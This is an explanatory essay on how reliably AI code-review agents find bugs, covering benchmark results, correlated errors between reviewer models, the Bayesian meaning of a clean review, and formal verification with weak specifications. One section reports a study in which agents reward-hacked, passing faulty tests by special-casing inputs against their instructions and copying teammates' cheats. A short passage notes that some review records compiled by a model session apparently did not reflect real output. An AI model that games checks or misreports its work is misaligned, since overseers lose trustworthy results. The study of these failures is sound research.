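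Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model in February 2026, found 47.7% of the bugs. Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% in July.

That is more than twice the best result on CR-Bench-v2, and the improvement seems to come mostly from better models rather than an easier benchmark. GPT-5-mini, which was run on both benchmarks, found 33.7% of the defects in CR-Bench-v2 and 33.4% of the CRBugBench bugs that surfaced after the merge, the half more comparable to CR-Bench-v2. Opus 5 found 64.2% of that half. The comparison between benchmarks is rough because it relies on one model in two different setups.

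All ten models found a larger share of the bugs that human reviewers had caught than of the bugs that had got past review. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the caught bugs, 15 percentage points more than its rate for the missed ones. A bug that one reviewer noticed is probably easier for the next reviewer to notice, so an answer key made only from human comments may overstate how well an agent finds the bugs that people miss.

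Part of the improvement between models also comes from saying more. The next table averages the two halves of CRBugBench.

| Model | Comments per pull request | Bugs found by the first comment | Bugs found by the first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3 | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 | 39% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.3 | 42% | 72% |

If a developer reads only the first comment, Opus 5 is six points better than Opus 4.6. The 24-point gap appears only if the developer reads five comments, and Opus 4.6 rarely wrote that many. Instructions can produce some of the same effect. When Yang, He and colleagues asked Opus 4.8 for a more comprehensive review, it wrote 4.7 comments per pull request and found 64% of the bugs. CRBugBench doesn't measure precision, so its results don't show how many of the extra comments were false alarms.

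The team built another 800 tasks from two very large private codebases at one company, and detection fell by as much as 25.5% compared with the open-source projects. Only 23% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, the project or how the program behaves when it runs. This difference in visibility explained about a fifth of the drop in detection. The models had also certainly never seen the private code in training, while they may have seen popular open-source projects.

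### The right file and the wrong bug

When agents miss a bug, they have usually opened the file that contains it. In CRBugBench, 96% of the runs by leading models opened the file with the defect and 80% commented on it, but only 56% identified the bug. Sometimes the pull request misled them. In a change to Selenium, a browser automation tool, the description and a code comment both stated what a condition was supposed to do, but the condition did something else. Every model approved the change.

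Yang, Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in security flaws. Their benchmark, SecPRBench, has 265 real changes that introduced vulnerabilities into nine large systems, including Firefox and OpenSSL. For most cases, they confirmed the flaw by running the same attack on the code before the change, after the change and after the later repair. The attack had to succeed after the change and fail on the other two versions. An agent got credit only if it explained the cause of the flaw, so a vague warning about the right line didn't count.

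Grok 4.6 found 78.1% of the flaws, GPT-6 Sol 76.2%, GLM 5.3 74.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 74.0%. The differences between these four are too small to rank them. In 68% of the misses, the agent flagged a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. For example, a nine-line change to curl left a request pointing at memory that the program would later release. All eight agents commented on the affected file, but four reported a memory leak and the three GPT agents reported a logic error. A developer who trusted either diagnosis might well have fixed the wrong problem.

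Here too, GPT-6 Sol did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the same setup, it found 58 flaws that the older model had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 have since come out and are stronger than any model in these tests, so the best current detection rates are probably higher.

### Finding a bug and finding this bug

AI systems have found serious flaws in well-known software, including the four catalogued ones from Agarwal's project. These finds don't show that the systems are excellent reviewers. Someone searching a large codebase can succeed by finding any serious flaw, and the ones they miss don't visibly count against them, whereas a reviewer has to find whatever is wrong with a particular change.

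*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find real bugs in 20 open-source projects as they stood on 1 January 2025. The study listed 2,457 bugs that were present on that date and that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. An agent given a whole project at once found under 1% of the listed bugs. Splitting the projects into 740 small batches of files helped a great deal, but the best run, by GPT-5.6 Sol at a cost of $1,185, found only 20.8%.

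That run reported 8,285 bugs, and only 6.7% of the reports matched one on the list, which is very low precision by the usual definition. But when Paina and colleagues had a panel of models check samples of reports from nine models, the panel confirmed about 85% as real bugs, and a human who checked 180 of them mostly agreed. The agents had found many real bugs that the maintainers hadn't fixed, and missed most of the bugs that the maintainers had fixed. Agents more often reported faulty arithmetic and comparisons, while maintainers more often fixed cases where the program failed to handle an input it was meant to support.

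Precision measured against an incomplete list of known bugs can be off by a factor of ten. The low detection rate doesn't apply to code review, where the agent has much less code to examine and knows where to start. But a long list of real bugs found is weak evidence of the share of bugs an agent finds, in a codebase or in a pull request.

### The companies' own figures

Companies that sell review agents mostly publish figures other than detection rates. Anthropic reports that 16% of its pull requests received substantive comments before it used its own Code Review product, and that 54% do now. Among pull requests that change more than 1,000 lines, 84% get findings, 7.5 on average. According to company figures quoted in Help Net Security's *New Claude tool uses AI agents to find bugs in pull requests*, 31% of pull requests under 50 lines get findings, and engineers mark less than 1% of all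 findings as incorrect. These figures show how often the product comments and how seldom users object, but not how many bugs it misses. The share of incorrect findings may also be higher than reported, because engineers may ignore a wrong comment without marking it.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) explains that OpenAI would accept a lower detection rate from its review agent, and trained it for precision first, because developers abandon a noisy reviewer. A comment is worth making if the probability that it is correct, times the harm it would prevent, exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected harm of a false alarm. Suppose a bug would waste 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm does harm equivalent to another 10. The agent should then comment if the probability that it is right is above about 21%. If the bug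 would waste only 5 minutes, the comment isn't worth making even if it is certain to be correct. An agent that follows this rule will deliberately leave some real defects unreported.

OpenAI reports that authors change their code after 52.7% of its AI reviewer's comments, but this figure doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses. OpenAI also tested detection on problems in its own codebase, using problems that an earlier OpenAI reviewer had flagged and people had confirmed. Missing a bug that the earlier reviewer had also missed therefore couldn't lower the new reviewer's score.

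That test is still valuable because it separates code by author. People wrote most of the code in the public benchmarks, but review agents increasingly check code written by other agents. GPT-5.1-Codex found a smaller share of the known problems in code written by Codex than in code written by people, and its detection rate fell faster on Codex's code when it had less time to think. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that generated code may be harder to check. But the same underlying model wrote and reviewed the Codex code, so shared blind spots may be part of the reason.

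## Does a second model catch what the first one missed?

If a reviewer shares blind spots with the code's author, the obvious remedy is to add a reviewer built on a different model. Even the best agents on CR-Bench-v2 missed about two thirds of the known defects, which leaves many for a second reviewer to find. How much the second reviewer adds depends on how good it is and whether it misses the same defects as the first.

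### The arithmetic of two reviewers

Suppose two reviewers each miss two thirds of the defects in some code. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer also misses two thirds of the defects the first one missed. Together they miss 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of the defects, or about 44%.

Their errors are correlated if they miss the same defects more often than that. The correlation coefficient, r, is 0 when the misses are independent. For two reviewers with the same miss rate, it is 1 when they miss exactly the same defects. If each reviewer misses a share m, then

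share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

The first term is the share of defects both reviewers would miss if their misses were independent, and the second is the additional share they would miss because their misses are correlated. With m = 2/3 and r = 0.5, the result is 4/9 + 0.5 × 2/9 = 5/9, or 56%. One reviewer alone would miss 67 of every 100 defects. An independent second reviewer would reduce that to 44, but with a correlation of 0.5 it would fall only to 56, so half the benefit is lost.

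Reviewers can have correlated errors without sharing any training or assumptions. Suppose half of the defects are so hard that every reviewer misses them, and each reviewer misses a third of the others by chance. Each reviewer then misses two thirds overall, and two of them together miss (1 + 1/9) / 2 = 56%, the same as if r were 0.5. Adding more reviewers of this kind soon stops helping. Ten independent reviewers would together miss under 2% of the defects, but ten of this kind would still miss 50%. To do better, a team needs a reviewer that finds different defects hard.

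### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers worried about correlated errors long before language models. In N-version programming, a method from the 1970s, several people or teams separately write the same program from one specification. All the versions run, and a vote decides the output. (Double programming in drug trials, where two people separately program the same analysis, uses a similar idea.) If the versions fail independently, two out of three will hardly ever fail on the same input.

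Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities, who were told not to discuss the work with one another, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more random cases and compared their output with a reference program's.

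Each version was very reliable on its own. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two versions failed together. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight versions failed.

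Some programmers had made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not at the limited precision the program used. More than one checked whether three points lie on a straight line but accounted for only one of the two angles at which they do. Programmers at different universities had faults in common, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several of them. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which they had cleaned up after an earlier experiment. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that testing may remove unusual mistakes more easily than common ones.

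The result started a long argument. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and some of his former students objected that the development process had been too casual, the testing too weak and the problem too small. They also said their own experiments at UCLA had turned out differently. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA group had counted identical faults but had never tested whether failures coincided more often than chance. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and many of the faults behind the joint failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment had looked unrelated. They also pointed to a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, which had confirmed their result using methods close to UCLA's. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues later published it as *An experimental evaluation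 of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991).

Voting reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A single version failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while groups of three failed on 0.004%. Knight and Leveson objected to calculating a system's reliability as if the errors were independent, not to voting itself. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs.

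### The same specification, forty years later

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the 1986 specification to 23 models running in five agent systems and asked each model for one version each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of those 48 versions never failed. But two or more versions failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently.

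Most of the failing programs got the same geometry wrong. The specification requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Changing the agent or the programming language didn't reliably prevent this error. In 87 of 158 pairs of failing programs from different agent systems, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

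Voting helped here too, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, more than half of the single-program average came from one program with 10,469 failures, which two sound programs can easily outvote. Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the group has made, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), a broader study, found similar results. It tested twelve models on 224 contest problems and discarded programs that failed basic tests. A single remaining program was fully correct 88% of the time, and a majority vote among five raised that to 91%. That gain was 44% of what would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, the vote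 achieved only 24% of the possible gain.

Giving the same model different instructions did not replace using a different model. Nogueira and colleagues told models to reason step by step or to try an unconventional solution, but this had almost no effect on which tests the programs failed. The instructions were for writing code, not reviewing it, but the result is a reason to doubt that giving one model several reviewer roles produces independent reviewers. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a second review would be especially useful.

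### Sixty per cent agreement on wrong answers

Models also share mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a leaderboard run at Stanford. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

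Two models agreed on more of their errors if they came from the same company, or if both were highly accurate, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer errors but agree on a larger share of them. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, since good models would all give the correct answer and all be marked wrong. The company name isn't always a good guide to whether two models will make the same errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

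The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It is not the r in the formula above, because it doesn't measure how often both are wrong. It is most relevant when a critic judges another agent's claims. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company as the grader.

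Shared errors also limit how much voting helps. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but that answer often lost the vote. Code reviewers don't need a majority, since one valid report of a bug is enough. But a team that considers every report has to sort the real bugs from the false alarms, and counting how many models agree is a poor way to do that.

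### One outside review or two inside ones

Song ran the most direct test of a second reviewer, extending the earlier work on fresh sessions to other models. The test used the same 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. The outside reviewers were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Song collected 900 review sessions across ten set-ups.

In the main comparison, a fresh session of Claude found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85, or 56.7% of all the errors. Two fresh sessions of Claude together found 64, or 42.7%. GPT-5.4 therefore added more than a second Claude session did.

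The two models' misses still overlapped. When two reviewers have different miss rates, a and b, the formula becomes

share missed by both = ab + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86, including 65 that both missed. If the two models' misses were independent, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors. The actual overlap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer uncovered only two more errors.

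Song also paired GPT-5.4 with itself. On the 29 pieces where no session had failed, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors, and the mixed pair found 82. That difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was better than Claude at reviewing this material, not because it was a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker outside model, didn't help in the same way. On its own, it scored no higher than Claude in a fresh session.

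The case for an outside reviewer is also weaker for code than for text. On the ten pieces of code, Claude's F1 score was 40.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 37.2% when it saw the original request and 29.8% when it saw only the code, as Claude did. GPT-5.4 did much better on the tutorials.

The records, which Song audited before the final analysis, also have problems. Song had no raw output for the 360 same-model sessions, only files that another Claude session had compiled. In the same-session run that Song couldn't verify, 92% of the reported findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files, so Song excluded the run. Song also excluded 14 outside-model sessions that had crashed or returned unreadable output, because the original scoring had counted them as reviews that found nothing.

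The other same-model records remain unverified, and the 42.7% depends on them. The automatic scoring may also have put Claude at a disadvantage, because it searched for keywords from Korean descriptions of the errors and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main run were in English. Other combinations of runs gave 45% to 57% for mixed pairs and 30% to 43% for pairs of Claude reviews, so the direction of the result was consistent, but its size is much less certain.

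Agarwal reports that in Refute-or-Promote, a critic from another model family found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that same-family reviewers had approved.

### When a review breaks working code

Song's reviewers only reported errors. A reviewer that edits the code can fix errors, but it can also cause regressions by breaking something that worked. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both effects on 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems. They tested Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in Codex, each as both generator and reviewer. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run code. It had to return a complete program, either the unchanged draft or a new version.

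| Generator | Reviewer | Problems passed, of 116 | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 106 (91.4%) | n/a | n/a |
| Claude | Claude | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 96 (82.8%) | 3 | 13 |
| Codex | None | 83 (71.6%) | n/a | n/a |
| Codex | Codex | 98 (84.5%) | 21 | 6 |
| Codex | Claude | 104 (89.7%) | 26 | 5 |

Claude's review greatly improved Codex's drafts, but Codex's review made Claude's drafts worse. In one regression, Claude had correctly computed the median of a moving window of numbers by keeping them in a sorted list. Codex replaced the list with a different data structure, and the new program failed the hidden tests. In another, Codex reviewed its own working draft and deleted a check needed for an unusual case. Successful reviews tended to fix one detail and leave the rest alone, though Xiang and colleagues base this on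 reading examples, not on a count. At least one of Claude's 26 fixes only removed formatting marks that had prevented the evaluator from reading the program.

Regressions matter more as drafts get better. Codex fixed 64% of its own failing drafts (21 of 33) and broke 7% of its working ones (6 of 83). At those rates, a review helps when 72% of the drafts work, as Codex's did, but the gains and losses cancel out when about 90% work, because few drafts are left to fix and many can be broken. The share of Claude's drafts that worked was already above that level.

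This explains only a small part of the damage. At the same rates, Codex's review would have left Claude with about one fewer solved problem, but it left Claude with ten fewer. Codex fixed only 3 of Claude's 10 failing drafts and broke 12% of the working ones. Claude also fixed only 3 of those 10, so they may simply have been hard problems. The numbers are small, and the drop from 91.4% to 82.8% is only just statistically significant at the usual threshold after correction for multiple comparisons.

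The set-up probably also encouraged regressions. The reviewer's program automatically replaced the draft, and nobody asked the reviewer to decide first whether the draft needed changing. In an ordinary pull request, the author could have rejected a bad suggestion. A reviewer with access to a test environment might also have found that its version was worse.

### A different model or a better one

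Claude's review raised Codex's score from 71.6% to 89.7%, a gain of 21 problems, but Codex gained 15 by reviewing itself. Switching reviewers therefore accounts for at most six of the 21, which makes the improvement weaker evidence for mixing models than it seems. Those six could be due to Claude's different training, or Claude could have been better at these problems.

Claude solved 106 problems on its own, at a cost of 23 cents per problem. When Claude reviewed Codex's drafts, the two models solved 104, at 44 cents per problem. Because the reviewer had to return a whole program, a strong reviewer could fix a bad draft by more or less solving the problem itself. Codex's review of Claude did harm even though the two models were just as different from each other, so model difference alone can't explain both results.

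Xiang and colleagues accept that their experiment can't show whether a reviewer does better because it is stronger or because it is a different model, and Song says the same about GPT-5.4. A study could separate the two explanations by having two equally strong models each review its own drafts and the other's. If both did better on the other's drafts, the likely reason would be the difference between the models. For now, there is better evidence for switching to a stronger reviewer than to one that is merely different.

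### Faults that spread between agents

Agents can also pick up faults from one another while they work, by reading each other's output. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

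Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Vaid then let agents read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record showed a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% of agents cheated too, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. The same pattern appeared in every OpenAI model tested. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record showed an accepted cheat.

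One experiment added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The reviewer and the agents were the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so in this case a shared model didn't produce a shared blind spot. But catching the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. Of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the record, nearly always labelled as rejected, 59 went on to cheat themselves.

A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to get past the test, which may be why rejecting it did so little to protect them. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected work from the record would stop the copying. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, the number of agents that copied an unlabelled cheat fell from 54 of 84 to 18.

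Starting a new conversation may help too. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. Vaid measured how agents write code, not how they review it, but a review agent may be influenced in the same way if it reads other agents' work and verdicts before forming its own.

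## What does it show when a review agent finds nothing?

When a review agent reports a defect, a developer can check the report. Farrag describes a review in which Claude Haiku rejected a short greatest common divisor function. Haiku traced the function with inputs 35 and 21 and found that it would keep calling itself with 14 and 21 and never finish. Haiku also proposed a fix, which returned the right answer, 7, and passed the tests. The developer can run both versions to confirm the defect and the fix, and so doesn't have to trust Haiku.

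When a review agent approves a change, it reports that it looked for defects and found none, usually without showing how thorough the search was. A single run can confirm a defect or refute a false report, as it did for OpenSSL, but it can't show that a change is free of defects, because another input might still fail.

### How much a clean review lowers the risk

Suppose a team receives 1,000 changes, and 100 of them contain a serious defect. A review agent flags a third of the defective changes, roughly the best result on CR-Bench-v2, and never raises a false alarm. It therefore passes 67 defective changes and all 900 sound ones. A clean review lowers the chance that a change is defective from 10% to 67 in 967, or 6.9%.

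Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general result. If p is the share of changes that are defective, d is the detection rate and f is the share of sound changes that the reviewer wrongly flags, then

chance that a passed change is defective = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

| Detection rate | False alarms on sound changes | Defective changes passed | Sound changes passed | Chance that a passed change is defective |
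|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | None | 67 | 900 | 6.9% |
| One third | 20% | 67 | 720 | 8.5% |
| 90% | None | 10 | 900 | 1.1% |
| 99.1% | None | 1 | 900 | 0.1% |

To bring the risk down to 1 in 1,000, the reviewer would have to find about 99.1% of the defective changes.

False alarms can make a clean review less reassuring. The reviewer in the second row passes the same 67 defective changes as before but flags 180 sound ones, so defective changes make up a larger share of what it passes. This assumes that false alarms occur only on sound changes. If they are just as common on defective changes whose real defect the reviewer missed, only 53 defective changes pass, and the chance that a passed change is defective goes back to 6.9%.

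The example also assumes that the reviewer finds defects in this code as often as it found the known ones in a benchmark. The 10% defect rate is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If only 1% of the changes were defective, a change that the same reviewer found nothing wrong with would still have a 0.7% chance of being defective. When a team's approved changes rarely fail, the reason may be careful programming more than the reviewer.

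Ten clean reviews from independent reviewers, each with a detection rate of one third, would lower the risk of a defect from 10% to 0.2%. But if half of the defects are too hard for any of them to find, as in the example in the previous section, ten clean reviews would still leave a risk of 5.3%.

### Fifty-five wrong patches

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured how often a current model approves bad code. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django. All had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but 55 were counted as wrong, nearly all because they failed a stronger set of tests. Opus could read the whole project, run commands and write its own tests.

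At high effort, a setting that makes the model do more work before it answers, Opus approved 25 of the 55 wrong patches and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones. Shen and colleagues calculate that about 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the ordinary tests are wrong. At that rate, an approval from Opus usefully lowers the chance that a patch is wrong, but only to 8.8%, or about one in eleven.

At low effort, Opus approved 37 of the wrong patches. In 18 of the 90 low-effort reviews, it produced no reasoning before its verdict. It approved all 18 patches, and six of them were wrong. Someone who sees only the verdict can't tell these approvals from ones that followed a long search. Asking for another review may not help either. When Opus reviewed 20 of the patches a second time at high effort, it gave the same verdict every time.

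An approval can be much stronger evidence than this. Farrag measured reviewers on short programs, and they accepted about 1% of the buggy ones. At that error rate, a clean review would lower a 10% risk of a bug to about 0.1%. Those programs were self-contained, and each came with a written requirement. The Django patches changed a large existing project, and each reviewer had only a bug report to compare them with. So the strength of an approval depends on the material under review as well as on the model. Farrag also cites research in which AI judges of code responded to surface features that shouldn't affect a verdict. Text within the reviewed material can mislead a reviewer too.

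### What reading the code cannot settle

Some of the 25 bad approvals may not have been mistakes. Shen and colleagues had a model judge whether each bug report required the behaviour that the stronger tests checked. The model judged that the report clearly did for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches. It judged that the report did not for 32 and that the answer was unclear for 14. The other three had no failing test to judge. The stronger tests came from the official fix, so they could check for behaviour that was in the fix but that nobody had asked for. No person repeated the classification, so the counts are rough. Still, they suggest that much of the disagreement between Opus and the tests was over what the code was supposed to do.

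A better model can't always tell whether code does what the user wanted. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reasonable program keeps one copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4. Another drops every number that appears more than once and returns 1, 3, 4. A reviewer who has only the request and the code can't tell which result the user wanted. A better model may guess right more often, since most people probably mean the first, and it may notice that the request is ambiguous. But if the user wanted the second, the reviewer has to learn that from the user.

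One way to find out what the user wants the code to do is to ask about specific cases. TiCoder, a system Lahiri describes, generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs where their results differ, and asks the user which result is right. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The developers only had to answer questions about examples, which is much easier than writing a complete requirement.

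Even a clear requirement can be wrong. Better models will probably catch more errors as large as the ward's milligram mistake. But if the requirement had said 12 micrograms instead of 10, the dose would look plausible, and only the ward's dosing chart or a pharmacist who knows the local protocol could show that it was wrong.

A reviewer also can't see everything about the system the code will run in. In Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026), an AI model tested zlib, a widely used compression library, and made it crash. Running the code confirmed the crash, but whether it could happen in practice depended on how another program called the library. Trail of Bits says weaker models tend to report crashes that can't occur under real conditions. A better model with access to the surrounding programs could often work out whether a crash can occur in practice. But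 it would still need measurements from the live system to know how much traffic arrives, whether a disk is full, or whether last night's backup can be restored.

### From tests to proofs

An approval that reports only a failed search is weak, and the natural alternative is a proof that there is nothing to find. Tests check a program on a limited number of inputs, whereas a machine-checked proof covers every input that the specification allows. *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes a method in between, bounded model checking, which searches for a fault in all possible runs of a program up to a fixed depth. It can miss a fault that appears only beyond that depth, though an added technique can sometimes extend the result to a full proof.

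To prove a program correct, someone first writes a formal specification, which states in logic what the program may assume about its input and what must be true of its output (the postcondition). A person or a model then writes the proof, and a separate program checks it. In some languages, such as Dafny, a verifier finds much of the proof automatically.

Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, give an example that shows how a proof can cover billions of inputs. The program reverses the digits of a whole number by repeatedly taking off the last digit and adding it to a result. From 123 it gets 12 and 3, then 1 and 32, then 0 and 321. Claude Opus 5.5 based its proof on a statement that is true at every step: adding the remaining digits in reverse order to the digits in the result gives the right answer. This is true at the start, when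 the result is empty, and each step keeps it true. Once no digits remain, the result must therefore be the right answer. The same argument works for every number, so nobody has to try them all. (If the reversed number is too large to store, the program returns 0, and the proof covers that case too.)

Proofs used to take far too much work for ordinary software. According to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), the team behind seL4, a proved operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. *VeriContest* (2026) introduced about a thousand verified programming problems in May, and the best model completed only 14% of the proofs. By October, Serbanuta and colleagues had used Opus 5.5 to prove all 1,325 theorems that they derived from the problems, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 each. The two results aren't directly comparable,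 because the models in the first test had one attempt, while Opus could revise its proofs using the checker's feedback. But finding the proof is clearly no longer the main obstacle on problems like these.

Opus received the specifications along with the code, and Serbanuta and colleagues don't yet know how well the method works when someone has to write the specifications from scratch. A proof shows only that the code matches its specification, so the human check moves from the code to the specification. A proof could show that the ward's dose calculator always meets the milligram requirement, even if that requirement were wrong.

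A specification isn't always easier to check than the code, either. The specification for the digit-reversing program defines the right answer with a second digit-reversing function, about as long as the program itself. Someone who misunderstood the task could make the same mistake in both.

### Verified against a weak specification

A specification can also leave out most of what matters. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) examines a verified program that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. The program's postcondition requires only that the answer not be negative, so Dafny also accepted a program that always answers 0. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program correctly answers 462.

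Silva and colleagues call a specification weak if it allows two different outputs for the same input, and strong if it allows only one. Their tool shows that a specification is weak by producing a second program that also passes verification and an input for which the two programs give different outputs. They applied it to 3,910 verified Dafny programs from two existing collections and found that 3,323 had weak specifications. Many of these were weak by design, because the larger collection was built by asking a model to write one strong and one weak specification for each problem. But among files in that collection with a single program, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were also weak. In the smaller collection, where people had assigned the labels, 19 of the 185 specifications labelled strong were weak.

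The tool can show that a specification allows different results, but it can't show that the specification is right. A weak specification isn't necessarily wrong, since some tasks have several acceptable answers. The milligram requirement is strong because it allows exactly one dose for each weight, but that doesn't make that dose right.

The problem also occurs outside exercises. Silva and colleagues recount an earlier study of IronFleet, a verified system that runs across several computers. Its specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so when researchers switched off the code that discards repeated requests, the system still passed verification.

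In the extreme case, a verified program has no postcondition at all. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, rebuilt an existing method for generating verified code and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs had a postcondition, probably because the sample program in the model's instructions had none. For the rest, Dafny had proved things like whether the program would finish, but nothing general about whether its answers were right. Although 92.6% of the programs passed the ordinary tests, anyone who took "99.1% verified" to mean that the answers were proved correct would have been badly misled.

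Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own stricter system, which required every component to have a postcondition tied to a separate specification. On two sets of problems, 11% and 15% of the fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak or wrong specifications are one likely cause, but errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to the final language could also explain some of the failures.

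### Who checks the specification?

Models can write formal specifications, but less reliably than they write code. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, asked six models to turn 581 problems from a programming-contest site into formal specifications. They tested the specifications on correct and incorrect answers, including tricky inputs that contestants had devised to break one another's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.8% of the specifications right, and GPT-5.3-Codex got 57.8%. GPT-5.3-Codex could still write a correct program for 153 of the 187 problems they examined where its specification was wrong. Newer models would probably do better, but the result shows that a model can write correct code for a problem and still get the specification wrong.

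Having an AI review the specification raises the same problem again. GPT-5.3-Codex approved 49 of 191 wrong specifications that it had written itself. This 74% detection rate is useful, but it would leave many errors hidden behind proofs that appear complete. AI review also helped in *AxDafny* (2026), where a model checked 250 specifications against the original problems and flagged 14, all of which the researchers then revised.

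Ordinary tests are a good way to check a specification because people can judge a concrete example more easily than a logical formula. For the ladder, one example with a known answer would have exposed the weak postcondition. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) reports that its tests exposed every defect in the specifications of 110 Dafny programs, including some where the code had already passed verification. This result depended on good tests, and someone still had to know the right answers.

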